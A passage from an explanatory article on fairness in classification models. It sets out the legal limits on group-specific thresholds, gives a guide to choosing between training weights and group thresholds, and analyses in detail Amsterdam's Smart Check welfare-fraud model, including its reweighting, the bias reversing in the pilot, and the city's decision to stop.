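The law distinguishes between using group data to correct bias and using it to decide cases. In the EU, Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as race or religion, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on July 27, 2026 and extended this legal basis, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The political agreement behind the new rule, Article 4a, also covers systems that are not high-risk, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. Providers of high-risk systems may still use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, according to DLA Piper. Whether a system may apply different thresholds to different people is a separate question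 for anti-discrimination law. In the US, Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex, and Singh and colleagues write that similar restrictions apply to lenders under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Group weights keep a single cutoff but are not automatically lawful, and Wilms and Heitz ask whether a model that reproduces group thresholds without the group label should also count as discriminatory. These laws protect people, so they apply less directly to thresholds for comments that only mention a group.

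### Choosing between weights and thresholds

A developer can go through these cases in order and stop at the first that applies:

- If the gap is already small, or the group has too few held-out cases to measure it, leave the decisions as they are and collect more data. Narla's tool widened most of the small gaps, and very small groups made its results misleading.
- If the model ranks the group's harmful and harmless cases poorly, improve the model or its training data first. On Surana's toxicity scores, group thresholds barely narrowed the gaps in error rates, and group weights reduced one type of ranking error while increasing the other.
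- If the system cannot know the group at decision time, or may not lawfully use it, put group weights in the training loss. Yang and colleagues proved that suitable weights can produce the best fair classifier even without the label. Take legal advice where the groups consist of people, and check that the weights have not faded during training.
- If the model is small or tightly restricted, try both methods and compare their accuracy at the same FPR gap. Woodworth and colleagues' second counterexample applies to such models, and weighted training beat a moved threshold in Finocchiaro and colleagues' tests of linear models.
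- In all other cases, set group thresholds on the most accurate model available, using held-out data. For tabular data, Cruz and Hardt's 11,000 models support this directly. For a large text classifier, the case rests on theory and on the problems with weights, which can fade in long training runs or, when they are very large, push harmless comments to extreme scores. A developer with enough computing power should therefore train a weighted version as well and compare the two at the same FPR gap.

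## A weighted model in use: welfare screening in Amsterdam

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model for bias and added group weights, which nearly closed the targeted gap in testing. When the city ran the weighted model on real applications, the bias reversed, and the city abandoned the project.

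### What the city built

An Amsterdam caseworker reviews every welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first review and send fewer people to investigators, with a larger share of investigations finding errors. Missed errors can also hurt applicants, who may have to repay the money later. The city cared more about preventing such debts than about catching as many fraudsters as possible, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

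The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up contributions from individual features so that staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out nationality, sex and age, as well as obvious stand-ins such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

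Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later audited the model. It explains in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The city could not reproduce its split between training and test data, and some of the audit's figures for the weighted model differ from those in the city's earlier bias report, though both sets show bias in the same direction.

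### Which error to equalise

The table uses figures from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* to show the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. A harmless application here is one that did not warrant investigation. The FNRs follow from the other figures.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
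| FPR | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| FNR | 41% | 56% |

Among applicants whose applications did not warrant investigation, the model was much more likely to flag those who were not Dutch. But a larger share of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong. Both can be true because the base rates differ. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data warranted investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones.

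The choice of measure therefore decided which group needed help. To make flags equally reliable across groups, the city would have had to require stronger evidence before flagging Dutch applicants. It chose instead to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of all people in a group who are wrongly flagged. City officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and they wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the share of flags that are wrong because they thought that measure concerned the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

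The false positive share has a practical advantage, since the city can calculate it by investigating only the flagged applications. The FPR also requires knowing how many unflagged applications were harmless. But the two measures can disagree, because

false positive share = FPR × share of the group that is harmless

If the city had reduced the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch level of 13.7%, their FPR would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. This is because only 40% of the non-Dutch applications were harmless. If 95 of a group's 100 applications contain errors and the model flags all 100, the false positive share is only 5%, although every harmless applicant faces an investigation. The false positive share also ignores missed errors, which matter for a city trying to keep people out of debt.

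### The weights and the test results

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged applications again, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few developers do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

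To correct the model, the city changed the weights of its training cases. For applicants with a non-Western nationality, harmless cases counted for more and cases worth investigating counted for less. For applicants with a Western nationality, the city did the reverse. It did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

These changes go in the same direction as Kamiran and Calders' rule. Applied to the Dutch and non-Dutch figures above, and assuming equally large groups, that rule would give these weights:

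| | Harmless | Investigation-worthy | Probability needed for a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch | 1.16 | 0.89 | 62% |
| Dutch | 0.88 | 1.13 | 50% |

Smart Check had no nationality feature, so its actual thresholds would have differed less between the groups than the last column suggests.

In testing, the weights made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, as the city had intended. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. Before the pilot, the city wrote in a public notice, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive traits.

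Other measures got worse, including the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, which grew substantially. This is expected when a model needs stronger evidence to flag members of the group whose flags were already more reliable. A model with better predictions could narrow both gaps, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling the trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

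The weights also widened a gap for full-time parents, who already had a higher FPR than other applicants under the first model. This may be because parents resembled Western applicants on some of the 15 features, so that weights meant to raise Western applicants' scores raised theirs too. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials of a related problem, that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

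*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations, in which reweighting did the most harm to small groups with high base rates, and neither parity measures nor overall accuracy revealed that harm. In Amsterdam, reweighting probably led to more missed errors among non-Western applicants, and so more debts later, but equal false positive shares could not show this.

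### The live pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, though the city's accounts give an April start. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps had reversed since the first test.

Accounts differ on whether the model otherwise performed well. Lighthouse Reports found that it increased the number of investigations and was barely more likely than caseworkers to find applications that warranted one. The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and describes the bias analysis as inconclusive.

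The pilot's design makes this hard to settle. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no comparison from the same months. But Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Randomly assigning applications to the model or to a caseworker would have given a clear answer.

### The threshold was probably too low

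More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, because the city had taken them from past investigations. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A model trained on the past investigations gives scores that are far too high for welfare recipients in general.

Suppose that exactly half the training cases warranted investigation, but only 7% of new applications did. The odds for new applications would then be 0.07/0.93, or 0.075 times the odds in the training data. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27, which this adjustment reduces to 0.096, a probability of about 9%. The city would therefore have investigated some people who were 91% likely to be harmless. It would have treated a missed error as about ten times as harmful as a needless investigation, although it had built the model partly to prevent needless investigations. To flag only applications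 that were more likely than not to warrant investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of 0.93.

The 7% comes from caseworkers' flags, so the true share could be higher. Even if it were 20%, the threshold of 0.56 would have corresponded to a probability of only 24%. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low, because the pilot produced many more false positives relative to misses than the earlier tests, and notes that the city could easily have raised it.

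### Why the bias reversed

Neither the low threshold nor the lower base rate explains the reversal. If the model's FPRs had stayed at the 34% and 26% calculated earlier, and 7% of applications in both groups had warranted investigation, the bias would have returned in its original direction, with false positive shares of 32% for non-Dutch applicants and 24% for Dutch ones.

The weights may have overcorrected. The training data came from people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious, and nationality may have been more strongly linked to errors among them than among ordinary applicants. A correction large enough for the training data would then be too large for the pilot. This could explain the reversal by nationality, but it does not easily explain the one between men and women, because the city had not weighted by sex.

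The difference between women and men could also be due to chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. That difference of 2.2 percentage points would have a standard error of 1.6 points, so it could easily be noise. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the difference would be 6.6 points with a standard error of 2.4, and would be unlikely to be due to chance.

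The labels could also have changed. The city admitted that deciding whether an application was investigation-worthy involved subjective judgement. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others, as caseworkers had. That might be a coincidence, but the same pattern would appear if investigators cleared people in those groups more readily, whoever had flagged them. Totals of right and wrong flags therefore cannot show whether the bias was in the model or in the investigators' judgements about its flags.

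In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) argues that methods which only equalise error rates often fail because they ignore why the rates differ. A model may predict less well for one group, the groups may really differ, or the labels may be wrong, and each problem needs a different remedy. When the data come only from cases that officials chose to inspect, reweighting can sometimes help if the data cover enough kinds of people, but usually the organisation has to collect new data by inspecting cases at random. If staff in Amsterdam had investigated a random sample of applications without knowing the model's scores, the city would have learned the true base rates and could have checked the applications the model did not flag as well as those it did.

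### The decision to stop

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. It could have continued only if the city was certain that the model did not discriminate unintentionally, and the evaluation could not provide that certainty. The city council agreed with his decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

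Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not rule out discrimination, but he and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The evidence partly supports them, because the threshold was easy to correct and the pilot was too small to measure the gaps precisely. However, more time would have been useful only if the team also had a better source of labels and a proper comparison with caseworkers.

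The critics' main objections did not depend on the pilot's results. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, called for an end to the project. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some features in response, including age, but went ahead. In November 2023, De Zwart advised the city to stop. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown that it needed the model enough to justify that risk. He has suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

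Weerts takes a position between the two sides. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she says that such systems should be possible in some cases if developers build them properly, but that this is expensive and the money might be better spent on preventing fraud. None of the 14 data professionals she interviewed in the Dutch public and semi-public sector used technical debiasing methods such as reweighting.

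Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that stopping it was also a choice, one that favoured a biased process. The city went back to caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. It promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
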